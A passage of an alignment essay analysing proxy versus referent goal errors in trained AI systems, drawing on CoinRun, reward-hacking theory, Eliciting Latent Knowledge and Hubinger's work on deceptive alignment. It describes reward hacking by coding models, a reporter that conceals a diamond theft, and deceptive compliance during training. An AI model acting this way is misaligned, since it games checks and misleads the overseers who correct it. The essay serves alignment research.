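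These mechanisms fit failures caused by growing skill better than failures caused by a new situation. An agent that heads for red things may fail in a new maze with blue doors, even though nobody has optimised anything harder, because the new maze broke the correlation.

The damage from harder optimisation can also appear late. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect proxy reward improves performance on the true objective up to a critical point, but often lowers it after that. The experiments vary the reward that developers set, whereas a proxy error concerns a goal inside the system, so the finding applies only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because both cases involve a hard search for whatever scores well on the wrong standard.

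### When a proxy cannot mislead

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe however hard a system pursues it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy can exist. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)   and   J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
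```

J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under two reward functions. The functions are *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another never raises one average while lowering the other. Two policies may still earn the same average under one function and different averages under the other.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy can also ignore small differences in value and still be unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the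 same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These cases are safe only because the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If it can also act at random, the pair with the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 under the proxy. Tossing a coin, then cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, is worth 0.5 on average under both. The coin toss is therefore better under the proxy but worse for the owner.

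Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their main theorem covers any set of policies with an "open" subset, which roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every slight adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them rates every policy the same. The theorem applies to the set of all policies, the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies with a little random exploration. Restricting an agent to high-scoring or nearly deterministic policies is therefore not enough to make a proxy safe.

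The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random in a finite environment. If at least two of the policies differ in how often they take some action in some situation, then every reward function forms an unhackable pair with another that isn't equivalent to it and doesn't rate all the policies the same. Both theorems hold regardless of how actions change the environment, but they assume a finite number of situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step.

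Skalse and colleagues wrote about rewards that developers choose, but their definition of unhackability compares any two standards, so one of them can be a learned goal. A system with a learned goal can score as well in every training situation as one that pursues the training objective, because the two goals need to agree only on which actions score highest. Unhackability is a much stronger condition, since it requires that the two never rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. If a system can adjust its action probabilities freely, almost any fixed goal that differs from the intended one will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

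The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but a system may never encounter it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it also counts cases where low proxy reward goes with high true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy wouldn't reward solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is unlikely to find a solution. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking in practice.

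*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy for the dust robot is a person who vacuums only the floor, for up to 20 minutes (10 on average), and leaves the room 10 points cleaner on average. The capable robot scores 50 points below this person, so it is reward hacking. The clumsy robot is too, because it leaves the room only 5 points cleaner, although it would have looked useful compared with doing nothing.

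### The agent that ran past the coin

The agent that kept running to the right when its coin was elsewhere appears to have had a proxy error. It played CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could handle levels they had never played. The character starts each level at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or runs out of time.

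Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen, and in training the coin always stood beside the wall at the right end of the level. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. In the causal terms of Hubinger and colleagues, this looks like side-effect alignment, because running right had always caused the agent to hit the coin.

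How often the agent missed the coin is hard to interpret, since an agent that just runs right will often bump into the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that just kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was merely better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

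The paper promotes a training method from its authors' company, Aligned AI, but these two figures are for an ordinary agent and a script. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and got considerably different scores. They too found that agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often than the baseline.

The clearest evidence is the agent's behavior after it missed the coin. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. An agent whose goal was the coin, and which had the skill to get that far, would have turned round.

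Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a growing share of levels, from none up to 20%. With a random coin in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level, their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

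A small amount of variety in training doesn't always work so well. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner was now an imperfect guide to the cheese in training.

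It's also uncertain exactly which proxy the CoinRun agent learned, since "move right" and "get to the wall" both fit its behaviour. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues suggest that two parts of the agent learned different proxies. The actor, which chooses actions, seems to have learned "move right", while the critic, which estimates future reward during training, appears to have assigned the most value to the wall.

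The script also casts doubt on whether the agent has a goal, since it scored nearly as well without one. A habit of running right and skill at avoiding obstacles would together produce much of the same behaviour as a stored goal of being further right. The formal test that separates agents from "devices" could help to settle which the agent has, but it isn't practical in a game of this size.

The same paper includes a game in which the proxy never perfectly matched the intended goal. In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. It earns a reward for each chest it opens. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, for example, half of the keys are useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened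 the remaining chests, which lowered its score because later rewards counted for slightly less.

Langosco and colleagues classify the key-collecting as an "instrumental goal", because keys are a means to opening chests. Despite the similar name, this differs from instrumental alignment, in which success causes the proxy. Here the proxy causes success, because a key helps to open a chest, so this is another case of side-effect alignment. CoinRun and Keys and Chests therefore provide evidence that agents can learn to value the means to a reward. Neither game tests the dust robot's error, in which a system values something that success produces.

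## Whether the two errors are really different

The CoinRun agent ran to the wall at the end of each level, which looks like a proxy error. It could also be described as a referent error, because the agent's goal referred to the wall when it should have referred to the coin. Similarly, an office assistant who serves the deputy instead of the head of the office looks like a case of referent error, but the deputy's satisfaction could also be called a proxy, because it went along with pleasing the head. If both descriptions fit every case, there is only one kind of error, and no reason to look for two methods of detecting or preventing it.

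### The case for a single error

The argument runs in four steps:

1. A wrong referent survives training only if following it led to the rewarded behaviour in the training situations.
2. It therefore went along with the intended target without being that target, which is what a proxy does. So every referent error is a proxy error.
3. A goal of pursuing a proxy is about that proxy. The proxy is the goal's referent, and it is the wrong one. So every proxy error is a referent error.
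4. The two labels therefore apply to exactly the same cases.

Step 1 follows from the definition of a candidate. Step 2 is also right, with a small correction. The deputy's satisfaction correlated with success, not the deputy, who is a person and doesn't correlate with anything. That satisfaction is a feature of the world, just as tidy desks are.

Step 3 is weaker because it uses "referent" in a looser sense. Redness, unlike the referent of a pointer goal, does not supply a standard for ranking actions. An agent that heads for red things has to rank its actions by a stored standard on which more red is better.

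A defender of the argument can repair this. The rule r in a pointer goal takes the world model M and returns a standard, r(M). Nothing in the notation stops r from ignoring M and returning the same standard every time:

```
r(M) = G   for every M
```

A fixed goal is then a pointer goal with a constant rule. Conversely, if the stored standard G is "the deputy is satisfied", the assistant's pointer goal becomes a fixed one. Since either error can be written as the other, the notation can't settle whether they are really different. The difference is real only if something about how the systems behave depends on it.

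### When somebody changes their mind

The most direct reply is that when the referent has a change of mind, what a pointer goal requires changes too, while a fixed goal stays the same. For example, if the deputy comes to like clutter, only the assistant who serves the deputy stops tidying.

One objection is that any goal leads to different behaviour when the facts change. The dust robot moves from the floor to the plant pot once it discovers the soil, and nobody concludes that its goal has changed. The deputy's new taste is likewise a change in the facts. The assistant still wants to satisfy the deputy, and only her methods have changed.

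I think the objection is right that her goal, described at that level, stays the same. But the two assistants still differ in how they rank finished outcomes. Imagine two photographs of the office at the end of the day, one tidy and one cluttered. The assistant who wants tidy desks can rank them at once, while the one who serves the deputy can't do so until she knows what the deputy likes. If V is the value that a system puts on an outcome, then:

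```
fixed goal:    V(outcome)
pointer goal:  V(outcome, what the referent wants)
```

New information about soil can change how the dust robot fills its bag, but the robot ranks a full bag above an empty one regardless of what anyone wants. Counting the deputy's wants as part of the outcome would hide the second input without removing it, because the value of the same office would still depend on what the deputy wants.

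This test gives an awkward result for the household robot, whose possible referents included the number in the log. A robot that follows this number ranks outcomes by it, not by the rule that produced it. If the app's makers change the rule, the robot changes its methods, as the dust robot does when it finds soil, but its goal, which is about a file, stays fixed. The app's score is also ambiguous, because a robot might value rooms that meet the app's current rule, whatever that is, or a high output from a certain piece of software. Goals about the reward process can therefore be either kind of error, and "reward-seeking" probably covers both.

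### Three interventions

Three changes to the household robot's world show how the two errors lead to different behaviour. Suppose in every training session the owner wanted bare floors and the app gave points for them, so the robot learned to keep the rug rolled up in a cupboard. It might have the correct pointer goal (do what the owner wants), a wrong pointer goal (do what meets the app's rule) or a proxy goal (bare floors). The table shows what the robot does under each goal after each change, provided it learns about the change and believes it.

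| Change | Follows the owner | Follows the app | Wants bare floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner decides she wants the rug out | Lays out the rug | Keeps it rolled up | Keeps it rolled up |
| The app starts giving points for a rug | Keeps it rolled up | Lays out the rug | Keeps it rolled up |
| The floor of a shed, which neither the owner nor the app cares about, is covered in boxes | Ignores the shed | Ignores the shed | Clears the shed |

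The table distinguishes the three goals because each makes the robot respond to a different change, but no single row is enough to tell all three apart. A designer would probably think of the test in the first row before the others, and in that test the two faulty robots do the same thing. From the owner's point of view, both are ignoring her, which may be why the argument for a single error is so tempting.

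The robot whose goal is bare floors may not have an error. If its designers intended it to keep floors bare, it has the right goal and should leave the rug in the cupboard. It has a proxy error only if they intended it to do what the owner wants. A system's failure to respond when someone changes their mind therefore shows that training went wrong only if the designers wanted it to respond.

False beliefs can also produce a misleading pattern. Redwood Research's imagined assistant, which wrongly believes the user wants whatever earns reward, would behave like the robot that follows the app. An experimenter would have to correct that belief and repeat the test.

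### What training was for

Another reply to the argument for a single error is that the app's score produced the reward, so a robot that follows the app is arguably doing what it was trained to do. The same can't be said of an agent that heads for red things, because the redness of the doors played no part in computing its reward. On this view, the two errors differ because only a wrong referent is a rival answer to the question of what the training was for.

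Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the best example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences, such as those that tamper with the camera, would produce a good picture even if the diamond were gone. The predictor must in some sense register the tampering, or it couldn't forecast the picture. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

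Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and works out whether it lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person would conclude from them. Both reporters give the same answers as long as people judge the scenes correctly. Their answers differ when a more capable AI steals the diamond and fools the camera, because the translator reports the theft while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

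Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since a person did produce them. If that person makes any mistakes in the training data, training favours the simulator, which copies them. It does this because it imitates a stage in the process that generates the feedback.

But what a system was trained for depends on its history, and two systems with identical parameters can have different histories. Suppose one robot trained on the app's scores and another on the owner's, and both happened to learn to follow the app. They would act alike in every room, yet only one of them would be following something that had a part in its training. The agent that followed its partner from sphere to sphere is also a problem for this reply, because its behaviour looks like a referent error even though the partner had no part in computing the reward, which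 depended only on the order of the spheres.

It isn't always clear what training was for, either. In the story by Shah and colleagues about the coding system, people merged only useful code during training, so every reward fits both "write useful code" and "get people to click merge". The developers could say which of these they would have rewarded if the system had started bribing people, but they never gave that reward, so it had no influence on the parameters. Asking what training was for doesn't define the error, but it is still a good way to list likely wrong referents, because each stage between a wish and a reward gives one possible answer.

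The reporter's error is also hard to classify. Suppose that after training, the people who watch the vault learn that thieves have been leaving glass copies of diamonds. Someone who saw the same video would now be less sure that the diamond was safe. A simulator that looks up what people currently believe would change its answer, although nothing in the vault had moved. This is a referent error, because the simulator has a pointer to the wrong thing, human judgement. But training might instead have built a copy of human reasoning, as it stood at the time, into the reporter's parameters. This second simulator would keep giving the old answer, and its error is a proxy error because its standard is fixed, even though that standard happens to describe a person.

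Both simulators would earn the same training score and miss the same theft, so the difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know where the diamond is. It matters to anyone who hopes to improve the reporter's answers by informing the people it imitates, because that could work with the simulator that looks up current beliefs but would have no effect on the other.

### How closely the wrong goal fits

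The two errors might also differ in how well they fit the training data. By definition, pursuing a wrong referent would have led to the same rewarded behaviour as pursuing the intended target in every training situation. A system can learn a proxy even when it fits the data less well than the intended target, as when the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese learned to go to a location instead.

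Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an imperfect proxy might do well by saving computation. A system that pursues only the final objective has to work out, while it is acting, which features of its surroundings lead to success. A system with useful proxies built in can skip this step and use the computation to make better plans. If the plans improve enough, it can outscore a system with exactly the right goal.

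Fit is the weakest of the replies for telling the errors apart, though, because proxies can fit perfectly, as the wall in CoinRun did in training, and pointers can fit badly. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger expects performance to suffer each time training gets a pointer slightly wrong, which could not happen if every wrong pointer matched the right one. My definition of a referent error includes a perfect match, but it hardly needs to. If the head and the deputy had disagreed once or twice in the assistant's first week, and she had still come to serve the deputy, she would have made the same kind of mistake.

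So the real difference between the two errors is one of content: whether the system's ranking of outcomes depends on somebody else's standard. The other two differences describe where wrong goals tend to come from and how well they tend to score.

### Cases that are hard to place

In the example of the button and the lamp, the reward depends on the lamp, and one agent wants button presses while the other wants light. Both goals are fixed and involve no pointer, so the agent that wants button presses has a proxy error. A third agent, whose goal is to do whatever the developers reward, would press the button as often as the others. Training cannot use the ten-second delay before the reward to distinguish the first two agents, but the third agent can infer from the delay that the developers are rewarding light.

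Suppose someone cuts the wire from the button and puts a lamp switch on the wall. The agent that wants button presses keeps pressing. The agent that wants light uses the switch, and so does the agent with the pointer goal, if it has made the inference. If the developers then announce that they will reward the sound of a buzzer instead, only the agent with the pointer goal looks for the buzzer. Information about the purpose of training is useful to that agent but not to the other two, which would be odd if all three had the same kind of goal.

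The distinction doesn't help us understand the CoinRun agent. The agent saw only the pixels of a game, so it had no way to learn what its developers wanted, let alone that they had changed their minds. The only intervention available was to move the correlate, which Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Saying that the agent's goal "referred to" the wall adds nothing to saying that its goal was the wall. A small game like this can be very good evidence about proxy errors but no evidence about referent errors.

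Hubinger's talk also describes an agent that uses an internal gold-coin detector to decide what to collect. The detector makes mistakes, so it might fire at a brass button. Whether the agent has the wrong goal depends on how it uses the detector. If its goal is to collect whatever sets off the detector, it has a proxy error and will collect the button even when it knows the button is brass. If its goal is to collect gold coins and it uses the detector only to find them, it has the right goal but an unreliable detector, and it will drop the button once it learns the button is brass.

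Hubinger describes a path, though he doesn't think it the most likely one, on which training later replaces the detector with a pointer to what the agent has learned about the intended target. Such a pointer need not involve anyone's wishes. An agent might pursue gold coins and change its mind about which objects are gold coins as it learns more about metals. Its goal depends on its world model, but would not change if its developers changed their minds. This counts as a fixed goal under the definitions used here, because the agent would not change it after learning about its training. I don't think the label matters much, as long as nobody expects such an agent to follow new instructions.

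The distinction is hardest to draw when a goal combines both errors. Suppose a household robot serves whoever is wearing the blue apron, because in training the owner always wore it. While she has it on, the robot does what she wants and adapts when she changes her mind, so it passes the test of a correct pointer. If a guest borrows the apron to cook dinner, the robot starts serving the guest. The robot has a pointer goal, but the rule that picks out the referent uses the blue apron as a proxy for being the owner, and the duckling's rule has the same flaw.

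Hubinger named this combination *corrigible pseudo-alignment* in a follow-up post, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*. The term describes a system whose pointer leads to a proxy that fails in new situations. In the 2019 paper, he and his colleagues had treated a system with a pointer to the training objective mostly as a success, but in the post he calls this arrangement unstable because it requires getting the pointer just right.

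I find this part of the argument for a single error convincing. Any rule that picks out a referent must use some description, such as "the person in the apron" or "the first thing I saw", and that description is the system's own. When it fits the wrong party, a correlate has failed, just as it has for the agent that heads for red things. A referent error can therefore be a proxy error in the rule for choosing whom to serve. The robot with the apron still differs from the one that wants bare floors, because it will do what its owner wants without retraining once she puts the apron back on.

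A commenter on the post raises a different difficulty, that it is unclear what "pointing to" an objective means inside a network. The commenter imagines a model made of 10 billion bits, in which flipping a certain 100 bits would leave the model just as capable but make it pursue a very different objective. Could such a model have internalised its objective, or must the 100 bits be a pointer? The number of bits doesn't settle this, because they might select one of several standards stored elsewhere in the parameters, which would make the goal fixed, or they might select a person in the world model whose wishes the system then looks up. The way to tell is to test whether new information about that person changes what the model pursues.

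### Systems without a definite goal

The distinction between referent errors and proxy errors assumes that a trained system has a goal definite enough to be of one kind or the other, and there are serious reasons to doubt this. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might or might not settle for cheese that it can only eat later. Each extra detail gives another goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far, and they see no general way to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. Examining the mouse's internal states doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what those states mean. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts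 to do so show only how well a formal model fits a system.

The household robot has the same problem. A robot that follows the owner might follow her wishes, her spoken wishes, or the wishes of whoever owns the house. An experimenter can separate any two of these by finding a case where they call for different actions, but there will always be other possible goals. I think this limits the distinction but doesn't make it useless. "What the app rewards" and "bare floors" differ by more than one extra condition. They lead to opposite actions when the app starts giving points for a rug, however many finer versions of each there are.

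Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which treats a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it is optimising for that goal. They point out that if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering about looks the same as pursuing it. A careless intervention, such as the owner deleting the app, would have the same defect. Nothing the robot did could then serve the app, so its behaviour would not show whether it had been following the app.

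Goals and beliefs also have to explain behaviour together. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), people can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because they have a fair idea of what animals want. With language models, researchers are often unsure of both, so many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same actions. The paper adds that there may be no fact about which combination a system has. This matters here because a system with the wrong referent and one that is mistaken about what the right referent wants differ only in whether we attribute the error to goals or beliefs. If no evidence could change the mistaken belief, I doubt the two would differ at all.

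Saying that a model wants something can also go beyond the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming for describing models as though they had beliefs, preferences and goals. In one example, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether these came from an evaluation. The models answered better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". Researchers could just as easily observe that a model's answers vary with what a grader rewards and conclude that the model wants to please the grader.

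Some researchers use words like "motivation" and "objective" with less commitment to what is inside the system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which treats a motivation as only a way of modelling behaviour, allows that a system may have different motivations in different contexts. Such a system might track its grader's preferences when it writes code and rely on fixed habits when it chats, so neither "referent error" nor "proxy error" would describe the system as a whole. Hubinger and colleagues separate the goal that a system uses in its own search from its *behavioural objective*, the goal that an observer would infer from what it does. Every object has a behavioural objective in this sense, though it can be trivial, as a bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is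 unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's more permissive standard, it makes sense to credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps explain and predict its behavior. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if one takes this standard seriously, the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. The same standard can apply to a particular kind of goal. "It follows the app" is a good description of a robot if it predicts the robot's behavior in new situations better than "it wants bare floors" does, and better than a list of the robot's past habits.

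Prediction needs some care. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that behavioural success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, since a system with the wrong goal may benefit from looking helpful. It also notes that claims about AI scheming are hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or some grounding in the system's internal mechanism.

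The distinction is usable only if the system represents other parties and what they want, since otherwise a pointer would have nothing to pick out. An experimenter must also name the rival goals beforehand, because "it has some wrong referent" fits almost any behaviour. She must then change what one party wants while keeping everything else the same, and check that the system has noticed the change and believes it. If a household robot adjusts to repeated updates to its app, in different homes and for rules it has never encountered, "it follows the app" is a fair description, but if it responds only to updates about rugs, it may just have a habit to do with rugs.

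## Which error training tends to produce

The agent that ran past the coin could only have made a proxy error, because its game contained nobody whose wishes it could follow. A language model has read about companies, raters and reward functions before anyone starts to reward it, so it could make either error. The error that training tends to produce therefore depends on what a system knows while its goals form. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether the knowledge or the goals come first.

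### Why proxies come first

A great many proxies may score as well in training as the one intended goal, so Hubinger and colleagues expect most systems that score well to have a wrong goal. Some proxies will also be simpler than the intended goal, which makes them more likely to be learned because training tends to find solutions with short descriptions.

Evolution is their main example. It selected early humans for spreading their genes, but people mostly care about food, company and avoiding pain. To care about their genes directly, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA, since nothing they could see or touch revealed that it existed. Hunger and pain relate directly to what the senses detect, so goals based on them take much less information to specify.

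Proxies can also save a lot of computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to realise that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. The saving is worthwhile only if the proxy has a fairly stable link to success. The saving grows in more complex environments, which also offer more proxies to choose from. Developers may penalise slow computation to discourage a network from running its own search, but if the network searches anyway, the penalty makes a proxy goal more likely.

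Training also adjusts each parameter given the current state of the others, so a new ability has to be useful straight away. A dust robot benefits from predicting how its movements will fill the bag, but predicting how a fuller bag affects the cleanliness of the room is of little use until it can make the first prediction. So it would probably become good at filling the bag first, and might come to care about the room later. Hubinger and colleagues call this argument informal, and it applies only if the system's computation divides into separate predictions like these.

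### Replacing proxies with a pointer

Hubinger's later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, also starts with a system full of proxies, but gives a reason they might not last. Training improves the system's proxies and its world model at the same time. Improving either one brings diminishing returns, so training is unlikely to perfect one before it starts on the other. On hard tasks, Hubinger expects most of the early gains to come from the world model, because it's fairly easy to find something that correlates with success but much harder to know enough about the world to achieve it. Developers of language models likewise use far more computing power on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than on the fine-tuning that follows.

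Eventually, the world model may represent what training rewards more accurately than the proxies do. Hubinger calls this gap an *overhang*. Suppose a robot's proxies lead it to the rewarded action in 90 sessions out of 100, but its world model can predict the rewarded action in 99. Training could correct the proxies one mistake at a time, or it could connect the robot's choices to that model and fix nine mistakes at once. The second option gives the robot a pointer goal. Hubinger thinks this could happen gradually, with a new circuit that uses the world model gaining influence as it outscores the old proxies.

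A pointer can also be shorter to describe. A system that has internalised a complicated objective must store all of it, while a system with a pointer stores only a way of finding the objective and reads the rest from its surroundings. But this reading takes time during the task, so pressure to be fast favours fixed goals.

The argument from overhang is strongest for complicated objectives. If the objective is as simple as predicting the next word, training might get the goal exactly right before the system learns much about how it is trained, in which case a pointer would be no improvement. A pointer also requires a model of the objective, so even a system that ends up with a pointer probably starts with proxy errors.

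### The long path to the right referent

The overhang favours having some pointer, but it gives much weaker pressure towards exactly the right one. In a talk, Hubinger describes a system that might obey whoever sits in a certain chair, when it should obey Bob, the head of the company. Suppose each session earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a visitor takes Bob's chair in one session out of 1,000. Moving the pointer from the chair to Bob raises the average reward by at most 0.001. If somebody tampers with Bob's typed instructions in one session out of 100,000, teaching the system to ignore the tampering raises the average by at most 0.00001. Each correction requires its own training cases, in which the wrong and right pointers lead to different rewards. When those cases are rare, the gain is tiny compared with what training could achieve by improving the system's skills.

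This is why Hubinger describes the route to the right pointer as long and difficult, though he thinks it is easier than perfecting the proxies. Training that ends before the rarer cases come up will leave the system with a referent error.

The system has no reason to fix the error itself. Suppose its goal points to one concept in its world model, "what the person in the chair wants", and it later forms a second, more accurate concept of what its designers want. Judged by the first concept, switching to the second would be a mistake. Only further training could redirect the goal to the second concept, and only in cases where the two concepts call for different actions. If the system had refined the first concept instead of forming a new one, its goal would have improved too.

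### Complying for the sake of a proxy

Training could also close the overhang without replacing the proxies. In Hubinger's example, an agent wants gold coins in the current episode, and training changes it to want gold coins for as long as it exists. If the agent understands how training works, it will now comply so that it can collect coins later, which is called deceptive alignment. Everything the agent knows about the objective then improves its score.

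A pointer doesn't have this advantage. Hubinger's duckling never switches to its mother, but a deceptive duckling would switch as soon as it learned that training rewarded switching. Once an agent complies for strategic reasons, its proxies no longer affect its score, so training does little to change them. The agent keeps whatever proxies it picked up early on, so it has a proxy error even though it behaves in training like a system with a perfect pointer.

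Hubinger also compares how many systems of each kind there are. There is roughly one way to have exactly the intended goal and several ways to point to it, but almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to comply. The simplest of these goals has a short description however complicated the training objective is. Deception does require extra computation, because the system has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should comply. Hubinger doubts that this will prevent deception, since strong pressure towards fast computation tends to make networks generalise badly. He concluded in 2022 that training would produce deceptive systems by default.

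There are good reasons to think this unlikely. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, changes a network in small steps that each have to improve performance. A slightly longer-term goal gives a system no reason to comply with training if the goal still doesn't extend past the end of training, and it can distract the system from the current task. Knowing that it is in training doesn't give a system a reason to comply either, unless it already has long-term goals. Each change is therefore of little use without the other. The 2019 paper also found it unclear what would encourage goals that extend across parameter updates, unless the tasks themselves required them.

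It also matters whether a model understands the training objective before or after it forms long-term goals. A language model learns about following instructions and ethical norms during pre-training, and its developers then tell it in plain words what they want. If understanding comes first, the easiest way for training to improve the model may be to make its goal point to that understanding. The understanding may be flawed, but the model can't use it to deceive anyone because it has no separate goal to protect. When a misunderstanding leads to low reward, training corrects the model's idea of the objective, and its goal along with it.

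This argument depends on long-term goals developing late in training, which becomes less safe to assume as developers train models on longer tasks. It is also more reassuring about deception than about referent errors. Suppose the grader makes consistent mistakes, and training corrects the model's idea of the objective whenever it disagrees with the grader. The model's goal could come to point to the grader's judgement, without the model ever having pretended to want anything else.

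### Whether reward becomes the referent

A pointer won't necessarily pick out reward, even though reward is the one thing every training task has in common. Hubinger doubts that a system could easily locate the reward signal. More basically, a system doesn't have to know about reward to learn from it, because the algorithm uses reward to strengthen the computations that led to an action.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as how to recognise rubbish or grasp a bottle. The robot becomes more likely to seek button presses only if the thought of the button was already influencing its actions. Later, if the robot wants the rubbish in the bin and understands what the button does, it may have a reason not to press it, because doing so would turn it into a robot that wants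 to press buttons.

Training selects just as strongly for systems that want something that always came with the reward, such as rubbish in bins, as for systems that want the reward itself. So the fact that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward does not show that it will produce systems that want reward, as is often argued. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. On this view, reward mostly builds habits and fixed goals, so we should expect proxy errors.

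Reward hacking doesn't show that a model wants reward. A coding model that writes a program to print the answers the tests expect has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it might just as well have wanted to pass them as to get the reward. A model that wanted reward for its own sake would reliably choose an unfinished task with a high reward over a finished task with none, and ordinary reward hacking doesn't offer that choice. When researchers at Anthropic gradually nudged versions of Claude towards rewriting their own reward function, the models did so in well under 1% of trials. Even a model that writes "I should do this to get a higher reward" may only be using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.

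The objection is weaker for language models than for the robot. Pre-training teaches them what reward is and exposes them to many stories about machines that seek it, so thoughts about reward can influence their actions from the start of reinforcement learning. Reasoning about reward became more common during the training of OpenAI's o3.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. Training on code strengthens a model's goal of writing tidy code, and training on poems strengthens its goal of rhyming, but both could strengthen a goal of pleasing the grader. That goal has no such advantage in a robot trained only to put rubbish in bins.

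### Adding up the selection pressures

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to combine these arguments by weighing a motivation's fitness together with its prior plausibility. An example with invented numbers shows how the same training run could favour either error.

Suppose the household robot starts with a weight of 100 on wanting bare floors, 10 on doing what the owner wants and 1 on doing what the app rewards. The weights represent how readily the network learns each goal, and bare floors, the proxy, has the largest because it is the simplest. A goal loses 10% of its weight whenever it calls for an action that earns less than the best available reward. The robot first trains in 50 homes where the owner wants a rug on the floor and the app gives points for it. It then trains in 30 homes where a camera fault makes the app give more points for hiding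 a dark floorboard under a mat, which the owner doesn't want.

| Stage of training | Bare floors | What the owner wants | What the app rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| After 50 homes with rugs | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| After 30 more homes with the camera fault | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 |

The leading goal was a proxy at first, then the correct pointer, and finally a pointer to the wrong referent. The rugs removed the proxy error because the feedback in those homes was correct. The camera fault then produced a referent error because the feedback was consistently wrong in a way that fit the app's rule but not the owner's wishes. If training had stopped after the rugs, the robot would have had the right goal. Without rugs or faults, all three weights would have stayed the same, so the proxy would have kept its initial lead.

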